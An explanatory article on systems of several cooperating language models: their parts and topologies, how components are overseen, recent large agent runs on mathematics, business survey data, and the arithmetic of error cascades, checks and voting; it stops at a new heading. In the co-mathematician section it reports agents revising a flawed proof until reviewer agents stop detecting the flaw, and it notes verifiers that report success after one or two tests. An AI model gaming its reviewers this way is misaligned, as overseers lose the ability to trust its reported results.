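# Systems of several language models: their growth, how errors spread through them, and what happens when their parts are poorly overseen

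## What is a multi-LLM system, and what are its parts?

A multi-LLM system is software in which two or more components built on large language models exchange outputs to do one task. One component might plan a piece of research, four others might search the web for different parts of it, and a sixth might add sources to the finished text. The components can run on different models or the same one. *ODSA* (Meng and Zhang, 2026) describes a system for answering hard exam and programming questions in which a single model plays every role and only the instructions differ.

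### Models, tool calls and agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its input, the prompt, usually contains standing instructions, context such as the conversation so far, and the task. Weber (2026) points out in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that a model cannot act and can only produce text. To look up a price or send an e-mail, it writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a function and supplies the parameters. The surrounding software reads the call, runs the function and can put the result into the next prompt. That software also holds the passwords and access rights, so whoever writes it decides which calls it runs.

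An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions with tools over several steps. Weber applies the word more broadly, to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, while other authors require tools, planning or some control over the order of the work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent's loop as three operations. At step t, the agent chooses an action based on its history, α_t = π(h_t); the environment returns an observation, o_t = E(α_t); and the software appends both to the history, so that h_{t+1} is h_t followed by (α_t, o_t). An agent that misreads something at step 3 therefore has the misreading in its history at step 4. Under the paper's definition, one model in one such loop is a single agent, even if it uses many tools and criticises its own drafts.

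### Why builders split the work

One reason is that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and its answers can get worse well before the window is full. *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a customer-support agent that must look up an order while it diagnoses a technical fault. The order history adds more than 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the conversation. A separate lookup component can read the history and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter.

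Specialisation is another reason to use separate components. An agent with twenty or more tools often picks the wrong one, and some instructions conflict, such as being patient when handling support requests and critical when reviewing code. Separate components can each have a short list of tools and one set of instructions.

The first reason people tend to think of for using several models is that they can work in parallel, and the evidence on whether this saves time is mixed. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that starts three to five search agents at once, each making several tool calls at once. The company reports that these changes cut research time on complex queries by up to 90% compared with its own earlier version, which searched one step at a time. Elsewhere, Anthropic says that systems of several agents often take longer in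 total than a single agent, and that their main benefit is covering more ground.

A builder can save money by sending easy questions to a small, cheap model and keeping the expensive one for hard questions. But every component needs its own copy of the background information, and the components must write messages to each other, which both use extra tokens. In Anthropic's testing, multi-agent versions used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks.

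The last reason is that a second component can check the first one's work without reading how the first arrived at it.

How much these reasons matter in practice is less clear. Anthropic reports that its research system beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test, which outsiders cannot inspect. It also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on a public test of web research. Part of the gain from splitting the work may therefore come from using more tokens. Anthropic has also seen teams work for months on elaborate designs, then find that a better prompt for one agent did as well. In October 2026 it published guidance on folding workers, which it calls subagents, back into the main agent. Anthropic sells its models by the token, so this advice runs against its immediate commercial interest, which is some reason to take it seriously.

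### The parts

The orchestrator divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent writes a plan and saves it outside its context, because the software truncates that context beyond 200,000 tokens. It then creates the search agents, reads their findings and decides whether to search further. The results depend heavily on how it words the assignments. Early versions gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", which led one search agent to look into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

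A worker does one assigned part of the task. In Meng and Zhang's system, each worker receives the problem, its own instruction and any earlier answers it has been told to compare, and it retains nothing afterwards. Only the orchestrator keeps the full record. This keeps irrelevant material out of the worker's context, but a worker in such a design cannot notice when its instruction conflicts with another worker's findings. The orchestrator has to notice the connection and pass the information on, and Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that critical details are often lost after several such handoffs.

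A router classifies each input and sends it to the component that handles inputs of that type. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) defines orchestration as the overall structure of connections and routing as the choice of which agent acts next within that structure. A router's errors can be hard to spot because, as Anthropic notes, if it misclassifies or drops a message, the task goes undone but nothing crashes.

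A verifier checks an output before anyone uses it. It can be another language model, an ordinary program such as a test suite, or a person. Meng and Zhang give their verifier only the problem and the proposed answer, and tell it to assume the answer is wrong and look for the reason. If the verifier cannot refute the answer, the answer stands. Vaguer instructions make a verifier much less effective. According to Anthropic, a verifier told only to check whether the output is "good" will approve nearly anything, and a common failure is to report success after one or two tests pass.

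Shared memory is a store, such as a database or a folder of files, that several components can read and write. Findings, including wrong ones, become available to all of them at once without passing through an orchestrator. Anthropic describes another problem, in which two agents keep responding to each other's notes and use tokens without making progress.

### Fixed pipelines and agents that choose their own steps

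Many builders now use the distinction Anthropic's *Building effective agents* draws between workflows and agents. In a workflow, the programmer sets the path in code, while an agent is a model that directs its own steps. Weber's practical test is whether a language model determines how many model calls the task takes or the designer fixed the number in advance. The simplest workflow is a pipeline, whose components run in a fixed order, each using the output of the one before. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) compares it to an assembly line where skilled workers make decisions at their own stations but nobody rearranges the line. A single step can therefore itself be an agent. Pipelines are more predictable than agents and easier to fit with automatic checks between steps, but agents suit tasks where nobody can list the steps beforehand.

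Suppose a company that services lifts uses a pipeline to prepare a customer's renewal offer from the expiring contract. The contract covers 40 lifts at €1,500 per lift per year, with a 2.5% discount, so the correct price is 40 × 1,500 × 0.975 = €58,500 a year. The first component misses the decimal point and reads the discount as 25%.

| Component | Receives | Passes on | Result of the misreading |
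|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | The scanned contract | The contract as plain text | The text has "25%" |
| Extractor | The plain text | A list of terms: lifts, rate, discount | Discount: 25% |
| Calculator | The list of terms | A yearly price | €45,000 |
| Reviewer | The list of terms and the price | Approval or rejection | Approval, since 40 × 1,500 × 0.75 is 45,000 |
| Sender | The approved price and the customer's address | An e-mail with the offer | An offer €13,500 a year too low |

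Four of the five components worked correctly. The reviewer did its arithmetic right, but it could check only against the extracted terms because no component after the reader had the scan. The reviewer might have caught the mistake if the scan had been in its prompt. A crude rule that sends any discount above 10% to a person would have caught it. Other errors are possible, since each of the five steps has its own error rate, and these add up along the chain.

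### Error cascades and model cascades

The misread discount is an error cascade, a mistake by one component that later components accept, build on or enlarge. Errors can also cascade without a chain of components. Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, considers workers that vote on an answer after receiving the same retrieved document. If the document is wrong, several workers may repeat its error, so a large majority can reflect a single mistake.

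A model cascade is a cost-saving design in which a cheap model answers first and the system passes hard cases to a stronger one. It differs from a router, which picks a model before any model has answered. It is also distinct from an error cascade, in which a mistake spreads from one part of a system to others, but it can start one. If the cheap model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, the stronger model never receives the case, and later steps build on the error.

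### Five topologies

The topology of a system is which components can send messages to which others. Kim and colleagues, who compared five topologies on the same tasks, describe an agent system as a set of agents, an environment, a set of communication links and a policy for coordinating the work. The topologies differ in their communication links, and so in what information can reach each component.

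A single agent has no links. Everything it has read and done is in one history, at least until that history outgrows the context window, but no separate component checks its work.

In an independent system, each worker a_i is linked only to an aggregator, so C = {(a_i, a_agg)} and workers receive nothing from each other. The aggregator receives all the outputs. In Kim and colleagues' version, it only joins them together without comparing them, so a contradiction between two workers remains in the result.

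A centralised system links each worker to an orchestrator, C = {(a_orch, a_i)}. The orchestrator sends the workers instructions and receives their reports. *InconLens* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing failures in such systems, describes the orchestrator as the component with a global view of progress. However, this view depends on what the workers report.

In a decentralised system, every agent can message every other, so C = {(a_i, a_j) : i ≠ j}. The agents debate in rounds until they reach a consensus, and each stores its own history of the debate. Five agents form ten pairs, while an orchestrator with five workers has five links. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents.

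A hybrid system has an orchestrator and a limited number of direct links between workers. Linked workers can compare findings, and the orchestrator may not receive what they exchange.

In all four multi-agent designs, links carry messages that are nearly always shorter than the work that produced them. Kim and colleagues treat this as a basic drawback of splitting a task, because several agents must compress what they know into messages and lose some of it, while a single agent keeps the full history. The list of five designs is also incomplete. The contract pipeline fits none of them, since its links run in one direction along a line, and *InconLens* counts systems with a shared message pool as a separate design. The topology also doesn't determine who has authority. The policy Ω determines whether the orchestrator can override a worker and when the work stops, so two systems with identical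 links can behave quite differently.

### Component oversight

Component oversight means knowing what each component is and what it is allowed to do, checking what it produces, and being able to stop it. A company can have any one of these without the others.

A component is defined by the model it runs on, its instructions, the tools it can call and its place in the system. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls much of this an "agent profile", which covers role, responsibilities, tool access and position in the workflow. Some products let builders configure each component separately. In Claude Code, a programming tool, each subagent has its own instructions, tool access and permissions, according to Anthropic's documentation. In the contract pipeline, only the sender needs an e-mail account. If the reader had one too, it could send an offer that the reviewer never approved.

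A verifier, a person, or what Weber calls a guardrail agent can do the checking. A guardrail agent compares the inputs and outputs of other agents with safety rules or access rights and blocks violations, but does not work on the task itself. Workflow platforms also offer checkpoints where a person inspects intermediate results, either on every run or only when the system marks a decision as critical or reports low confidence. Weber notes that nobody inspects them outside those checkpoints. A reader that reported "25%" with high confidence would not trigger the second kind of checkpoint.

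Stopping a component requires a control that works while the component is running. *How Agents Manage Other Agents* describes designs in which the main agent can list its subagents, message them and shut them down. In Anthropic's research system, as the company described it in 2025, the lead agent waited for each group of search agents to finish and could not steer them in the meantime. Many systems rely instead on automatic limits, which can let unverified answers through. Meng and Zhang allow the orchestrator five attempts to have an answer accepted, because a verifier that rejected everything would otherwise keep the system running forever, and the fifth answer goes out without verification. In the contract pipeline, the control has to act before the sender sends the offer, because shutting the system down afterwards does not retrieve it.

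## How widely are these systems used in research and industry?

Researchers in 2026 run systems of dozens or hundreds of agents, and in one case about 10,000, mostly on mathematics and other theoretical work. Companies appear to be far more cautious. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the business agents surveyed in 2025 took ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in. The survey is a better guide to ordinary use than the research systems are, although it is a year old and does not count systems of cooperating agents separately.

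### From assigned roles to models trained to cooperate

The multi-agent frameworks of 2023 mostly worked by role-play. A developer assigned roles such as manager, programmer and tester to copies of one model, and decided in advance which copies would send messages to which. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on cooperation between agents, long thought that the field relied on strategies that needed too much human guidance, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. He gave no example, but he probably meant hand-written roles and hierarchies.

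Part of the difficulty was that OpenAI had trained its earlier reasoning models to work alone, so messages from other agents disrupted them. The company now trains some models alongside other agents, with messaging tools and a shared objective. These agents can divide up a task without a programmer specifying how. The hundreds of OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 formed teams without being told to.

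The largest published runs grew quickly. Anthropic's research system of 2025 started three to five search agents at a time. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a run with about sixty subagents, which Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. A staff member with no mathematical training had asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that certain special points of a function all lie on one line. The model did not prove it. It did prove that more than 66% of the points lie on the line, where the best earlier result was about 42%. Mathematicians then condensed the argument and looked for gaps, and a later independent proof reached the same figures by a different method. (In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the whole hypothesis, found with Claude, as Understanding AI's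 *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports.)

A month after the sixty-subagent run, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on a single problem. Both companies sell models and have very large computing budgets, so neither run shows what a typical research group does.

### Google's AI co-mathematician

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google DeepMind built for mathematical research lasting days or weeks. It runs on commercially available Gemini models with no special training. The mathematician talks to a project coordinator, an orchestrator that first agrees with the user on the exact question and a list of goals, then opens separate workstreams for the goals. Each workstream has its own coordinator, which can start further agents to search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. All the agents write to a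 shared file system and send each other messages.

The paper works through an example from geometry, an attempt to find an upper limit on the area of a "sofa" that can get round both left-hand and right-hand corners. One workstream collects the methods behind earlier limits. Another designs a computer search, has a model prove that the search would yield a valid limit, and has a coding agent write the program. A third imports the program and runs it on many machines, so it depends entirely on the second workstream's design being correct.

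Fixed software rules restrict what the agents can declare finished. A coding agent cannot mark its code as done until the tests pass and a reviewer agent accepts it. A workstream's report needs the approval of every reviewer agent assigned to it. If the coordinator cannot get that approval, it escalates the problem, and the user sees the work marked as unfinished. The reviewers are language models too, and the system has no formal proof checker. Zheng and colleagues report that, in rare cases, an agent that cannot repair a flawed argument keeps revising it until the reviewers no longer detect the flaw.

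Human experts have checked some of the output. The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on an open question in group theory, and it first produced a proof that a reviewer agent had already rejected. Lackenby read it anyway, thought the strategy very clever, and realised he knew how to fill the gap. The system then wrote up a complete proof, which he generalised. A second user, G. Bérczi, received proofs of two conjectures, which were still under detailed review when the paper came out in May 2026. A third, S. Rezchikov, got a lemma that held up under careful checking. The developers chose which successes to present, and acknowledge that other users found the system less useful.

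Epoch AI, an outside research organisation, tested the co-mathematician's problem-solving, but not its proofs, on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch runs. Epoch entered the problems itself, and the developers could see neither the problems nor the system's work on them. The co-mathematician solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%, which was a record at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is built on, had scored 19%.

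The comparison was uneven, so the difference may not be due to the division of labour. The co-mathematician had up to 48 hours per problem and no limit on tokens, whereas Epoch's standard set-up caps them. The gain Anthropic reported for its research system may not be due to the division of labour either.

### OpenAI's run of about 10,000 agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether their solutions in three dimensions always stay smooth or can blow up, meaning that the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had constructed a solution that blows up.

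OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the run, which began on 1 September. The company divided the agents into groups, and each agent could message others in its group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups received versions of the problem that ask for a proof that solutions stay smooth, and others received versions that one example of a blow-up would settle. Other groups worked on different famous problems and some easier ones.

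Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, about the Euler equations for a fluid with no viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the Euler result. During the run, the staff switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that succeeded had received this kind of guidance and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It reached a proof about 88 hours after the start.

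People chose the problem, moved the resources and decided when to pass findings between groups. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's team also relied heavily on a technique that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had built blow-ups in related equations by pushing the fluid with an irregular force, and the remaining step was to do the same with a smooth force.

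The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced roughly 130 billion tokens while working on the Navier–Stokes problem. That is about one message per 48,000 tokens, so most of the output was probably the agents' own work rather than messages to each other. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

### How far outsiders have checked the proof

After the agents finished, a different model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 hours translating the result into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. The code passed this check, but people still have to confirm that the statement it proves is the one mathematicians wanted to prove.

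Another problem is that the Lean proof may not be the proof in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) illustrate this with school algebra in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They wrote an incorrect proof of the true statement that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. Their proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to write their argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. Anyone who saw only that the code had passed would conclude that the original argument was correct.

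They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's release. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a function N⁻¹F and its derivatives up to order m by those of F up to order m + 4:

‖N⁻¹F‖ (order m) ≤ C_m ‖F‖ (order m + 4)

The closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker, since it needs derivatives of F up to order m + 5, and its proof sums a different series. A bound involving the fluid's pressure also has a different form in the code and a substantially different proof.

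Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the written proof is correct, but they accept that the code establishes the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. In multi-LLM terms, one set of components wrote the argument, another component translated it, and the checker verified only the translation. An error in the written argument could therefore go undetected even if the checker worked perfectly.

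The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled" and that it would take its time over the evaluation. Later that month, Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote that independent review of the 166-page paper was incomplete. The first two papers on the construction by other researchers assumed it was correct. So the theorem is probably true, but the written proof is unconfirmed.

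It also settles a version of the problem in which an outside force drives the fluid, which many mathematicians find less interesting. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper claiming a blow-up with no outside force. When Hindustan Times covered the claim in *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the Lean statement matched the real problem, and a numerical certificate that the proof depends on was still unreleased.

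### What the extra agents contribute

Advocates argue that large swarms turn more computing power into better results. *Understanding AI* compares this with the reasoning models of 2024, which gave better answers when they generated more text first. A swarm can also try many approaches at once. Some OpenAI researchers have called swarms a new scaling law.

Brown, who is often seen as the main advocate of this view, gives the underlying model most of the credit for the Navier–Stokes result. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said. He said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not tried this because such runs cost so much. He did, however, describe the moment when agents in training began to message each other as one of the most striking of his recent career.

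Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that extra agents mainly save time. Going from one agent to ten brought the largest improvement. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, has estimated the diminishing returns using a model that economists apply to human teams. In the model's usual form, n workers make progress n^λ times as fast as one, where λ = 1 means no effort is wasted. Ord estimates λ at between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. If that range held for 10,000 agents, they would work between 100 and about 630 times as fast as one agent, while using 10,000 times the computing power at any moment. No one knows whether the range holds at that size or for OpenAI's unreleased model.

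Some evidence suggests that teams can do more than save time. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, reported in September 2026 that teams scored higher on certain benchmarks than single agents that had plenty of time and resources. The team also completed one task that no single agent did. The result covers a handful of tasks, and the advantage was greatest on long tasks where the agents could check their progress.

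### Research groups without their own models

A group can run a swarm without owning a frontier model. Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University used ordinary coding agents. They gave the agents a description of a topic or a whole field, access to papers and computing tools, and a standing instruction to make correct and useful progress without stopping, but no scientific ideas. A fresh agent reviewed each result. Within weeks the agents had written research notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, along with proposals for laboratory experiments in a sixth.

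The two researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they estimate that a full review would take them months. So no human has read most of this work thoroughly, not even the people who commissioned it. The researchers released it unedited and invited others to repeat the experiment.

Some of the results came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been on public sale for almost two months, so many other groups could have done the same. It is hard to tell how many have. Gusev and Bernal Neira believe that many researchers use these models without discussing it openly. They cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. The survey covers AI in general and doesn't measure how many scientists use several agents together.

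### What companies were running in 2025

Businesses face the same shortage of people to check the work, and those that Pan and colleagues studied responded by limiting what their agents do. The researchers interviewed 20 teams and ran an online survey between April and November 2025. The survey drew 306 valid responses, and the main results concern the 86 that described a system in production or in a pilot.

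Every survey question was optional, so the number of answers behind each percentage varies a great deal.

| Finding | Share | Number of systems |
|---|---|---|
| Runs at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 (survey) |
| Runs fewer than 5 steps before a person intervenes | 47% | 60 (survey) |
| Uses people to evaluate its output | 74% | 31 (survey) |
| Uses a language model to evaluate its output | 52% | 31 (survey) |
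| Uses more than one model | 59% | 22 (survey) |
| Follows a workflow that the builders structured in advance | 80% | 20 (interviews) |
| Has no formal benchmark | 75% | 20 (interviews) |
| Uses models without further training | 70% | 20 (interviews) |

The 74% is the share of respondents who use human evaluation at all, since they could select several methods, though Pan and colleagues summarise it as agents depending "primarily" on human evaluation. 39% combined it with a language-model judge. Every interviewed team that used such a judge also used human evaluation. At two of these teams, the judge scored its confidence in each answer, and experts reviewed the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

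A typical system described in the interviews is more like the pipelines and workflows described earlier than like a swarm. One company's agent helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers. It looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent has some freedom within each step but cannot change the order. Other teams had pipelines of more than twenty subtasks. Only one of the 20 interviewed teams let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in an isolated environment with strict automatic tests.

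The teams also limited the damage a mistake could do. One system that helps engineers investigate faults can read the live systems but not change them, and it writes a report for an engineer to act on. Other teams test an agent's changes in isolation first, or give the agent the same access rights as its user. Many companies release a system first to their own employees, who are at hand to notice errors. Of the surveyed systems, 52% served employees, 40% served outside customers, and about 8% served other software.

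Two-thirds of the systems were allowed to take minutes or longer to respond, since the alternative was usually a person who would take even longer. The most common reason for building an agent was higher productivity, which 80% of respondents gave. As their main difficulty in development, 38% named core technical performance, which includes reliability, and only 3% named governance. That is a low figure given that 69% of the systems retrieve confidential data, though teams that have already restricted an agent heavily may feel they have dealt with governance.

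The sample has some obvious weaknesses. Pan and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks and through events for people who build agents, many of them connected with Berkeley. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. By design, the study excluded companies whose agents failed and were withdrawn. Even if the sample were perfectly random, 22 answers would be consistent with a true share of multi-model systems anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%. Pan and colleagues offer the results as qualitative evidence of how builders work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

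The study ended before the large runs of 2026, so it may already understate how long companies let agents work. But a better model does not automatically remove the teams' reasons for limiting their agents. Several teams found that a new model broke instructions and tests they had written for the old one, and some had to keep both models running.

### Figures that people confuse

Surveys often report the share of firms that use any AI agent. A company with one chatbot that can search its help pages counts toward that share, so the share can rise even if no firm adopts a multi-LLM system.

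None of the 13 findings in Pan and colleagues' paper gives the share of firms that run several cooperating agents, which would be much more useful than their 59% figure for systems with more than one model. That figure could overstate or understate the use of cooperating agents. It would include an old model running beside its replacement, even if the two exchange nothing, and exclude Meng and Zhang's question-answering system, in which one model plays every role.

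Vendors advertise the largest number of agents their products can run at once, which customers may never approach. OpenAI's figure of 10,000 is stronger evidence because it comes from an actual run, but that was a single run by the company on its own machines.

Analyst firms sometimes publish the number of customer enquiries they receive about multi-agent systems. These counts measure interest rather than use, because a customer who enquires may never build a system, and a company that already runs one may have no reason to ask.

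Neither the survey nor the companies' accounts measure how many multi-LLM systems are deployed, how many components they usually have, or how many firms have tried one and abandoned it. The figures on human checking come from builders' reports about their own products. Pan and colleagues are now working on direct audits of deployed systems, which could show whether people intervene as often as the builders report.

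## Why do small errors add up along a chain?

Most of the business agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed took at most ten steps before a person intervened. One reason for such limits is that the chance of at least one error grows with each step. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will get ten steps in a row right only about 60% of the time, and twenty in a row about 36%.

### The product rule

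Suppose that a chain has n steps, that its result is right only if every step is right, and that each step succeeds with probability p regardless of what happens at the others. The first step succeeds in a share p of runs. The second succeeds in a share p of those, which leaves p × p of all runs. Every further step multiplies the figure by p again, so

P(chain succeeds) = pⁿ

If each of the five components in the contract pipeline is right 90% of the time, the offer is right only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time, so roughly four offers in ten are wrong.

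| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

When errors are rare, a chain's chance of failure is close to the sum of its steps' error rates. If errors are independent and any error makes the run fail, a chain of five steps, each with a 1% error rate, fails 4.9% of the time, and the sum is 5%. With a 10% error rate at each step, the chain fails 41% of the time, but the sum is 50% because it counts runs with two or more errors more than once.

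A chain's chance of success falls exponentially with its length. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that N independent steps with error rate ε all succeed with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−εN). Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore allows a chain about ten times as long with the same overall success rate. The chance of success drops below one half at 69 steps if each step is 99% reliable, and at 693 steps if each is 99.9% reliable.

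If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the probability of completing a million steps in a row without an error is about e^(−1000), which is effectively zero. Yet *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that did so on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. A system can get that far only if it removes almost every error before the next step uses it.

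The puzzle also makes p easy to measure. Every agent has the same strategy in its prompt, so the researchers know the correct move at each step and can test a random sample of steps, starting each from the right position. The error rate stayed stable as they added disks. Few business tasks have a known correct answer for every intermediate step, so most companies can only estimate p roughly.

### Checks and retries

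Now add a check after each step that catches a share d of the errors, and let the component try again once when the check catches something. A step can then end well in two ways. Either the first attempt is right, or it is wrong, the check catches it and the second attempt is right. Together these have probability

p + (1 − p)dp

With p = 0.9 and d = 0.5, each step succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.945, and all five succeed 0.945⁵ ≈ 75% of the time. A check that misses half of all errors therefore raises the contract pipeline's success rate from 59% to 75%, and a perfect check would raise it to 95%.

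The formula ignores false alarms. If the check also rejects a share f of the correct outputs, and the system always keeps the second attempt, each step succeeds with probability p + p(1 − p)(d − f). The check then helps only if it rejects wrong outputs more often than right ones. With f = 0.1, the chance that all five steps succeed falls from 75% to 72%, and the company also pays for the unnecessary retries. Meng and Zhang's verifier is instructed to assume that every answer is wrong, so it may well have a high f along with its high d.

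A more serious problem is that the formula gives the second attempt the same chance of success as the first. A reader that misses a decimal point in a faint scan will probably miss it again.

Results from *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) suggest that repeated attempts at a task are far from independent. *APIFlow-Bench* gave 19 models five attempts at each of 467 tasks that involve calling web services. The weakest model, GPT-5.4-mini, passed 68.5% of its attempts. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, at least one of five would succeed on 99.7% of the tasks. Yet no model passed more than 92.3% of the tasks even once. On 18 tasks, every model failed all five attempts. Failures cluster on particular tasks, and those are the tasks a system would retry.

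Some steps, such as e-mailing the offer, also allow no second attempt.

### Voting and shared errors

Instead of checking one reader, the lift company could run three and take the majority reading. If each is right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At p = 0.9, if the three readers err independently, the majority is right 0.729 + 0.243 = 97.2% of the time. If they always err together, the majority is right 90% of the time, and the company has paid for three readings to get the accuracy of one. If they err together on half the contracts and independently on the rest, the majority is right 93.6% of the time.

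*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes a voting design for business use, lists the assumptions behind the optimistic figure. Errors must be independent, each component must be wrong less than half the time, and components that err must not converge on the same wrong answer. The second condition is needed because voting lowers accuracy when components are usually wrong. Three independent components that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35% of the time.

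The paper treats the runs as independent because each uses a different random seed and sampling temperature, settings that vary how the model picks its words. It also analyses what happens when this assumption is relaxed. The justification seems weak because the three readings will vary but still come from the same scan and from readers with the same training. Replacing two of the readers with other companies' models only partly helps, since different models make many of the same mistakes.

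Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested six designs, including voting and debate, on questions that require facts from several documents. Putting an error into the input that all the agents share lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while putting one into a single agent's input lowered it by about 2 to 4. Part of the gap must come from the number of agents that saw the error, but the result fits Kurni's warning about workers that vote after reading the same wrong document.

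### Why the product is neither a floor nor a forecast

For given error rates, a chain is more likely to finish without error when its steps tend to err in the same runs, although such shared errors make voting less reliable. If five steps are each right in 90% of runs, the share of runs with no error can be anywhere from 50%, when no two errors fall in the same run, to 90%, when all errors fall in the same runs. Multiplying the five success rates, which assumes that errors are independent, gives 59%, near the bottom of that range. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which studies chains of agents under attack, states formally that when errors are positively associated, the chance that no agent errs is at least the product of the success rates. One minus that product is therefore a coarse upper limit on the chance of failure, not a "universal law".

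In most chains, errors at different steps are probably positively associated. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes a tax workflow, fairly close to the contract example, in which one wrong classification can bias the later decisions on jurisdiction, rate and exemption. If all three later decisions are wrong as a result, the four errors still produce only one wrong tax return. The paper therefore uses the product of the steps' success rates as a reference point, not as a prediction of results.

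The product also leaves out what later components do with an error. They may correct it, in which case the chain succeeds although a step failed. They may ignore it, as when the reader garbles a clause that doesn't affect the price. Or they may enlarge it, as when the missing decimal point in the misread discount leads to an offer €13,500 too low. A rule that counts only whether each step succeeded doesn't measure the size of the damage.

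Wan and colleagues at Postman, which sells tools for building web services, tested the rule directly in APIFlow-Bench. They gave the models the same subtasks one at a time and in chains of up to twenty. The rule predicts a chain's pass rate by multiplying the pass rates on its single subtasks. For chains of two, the predicted and actual rates agreed at about 84%. For chains of twenty, the rule predicted 41.4%, but the models passed 74.4%.

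The researchers offer two explanations. One is that a model that copes with the early subtasks in a simulated service tends to cope with the later ones too, which is positive association again. The other is that the grading covered only the last subtask and the earlier results it depended on, so a run could fail at an intermediate step and still pass. Successful runs on the twenty-subtask chains made a median of 14 calls, which suggests that many of them never did all twenty subtasks separately. The study does not show how much each explanation contributes.

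The 74.4% rate excludes two simulated services on which no model completed the twenty-subtask chain. Including them lowers the rate to 60.9%. The test also used single agents, so while it is good evidence against using the product as a forecast, it does not show that a pipeline of separate components would exceed the product by nearly as much.

The forecast can also be too optimistic, for example when p is taken from a model's overconfident estimates of its own accuracy. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes chains of four unrelated questions, for which one open model stated its confidence in each answer. Its confidence averaged between 90% and 98%. Multiplying the figures together gave a forecast that between 65% and 91% of chains would be entirely correct, depending on the set-up, but only 29% to 42% were. If the errors were independent, the model was right on roughly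 73% to 81% of the single questions, and multiplying its stated confidences turned a modest overestimate on each question into a much larger one for the whole chain.

### What later components can see

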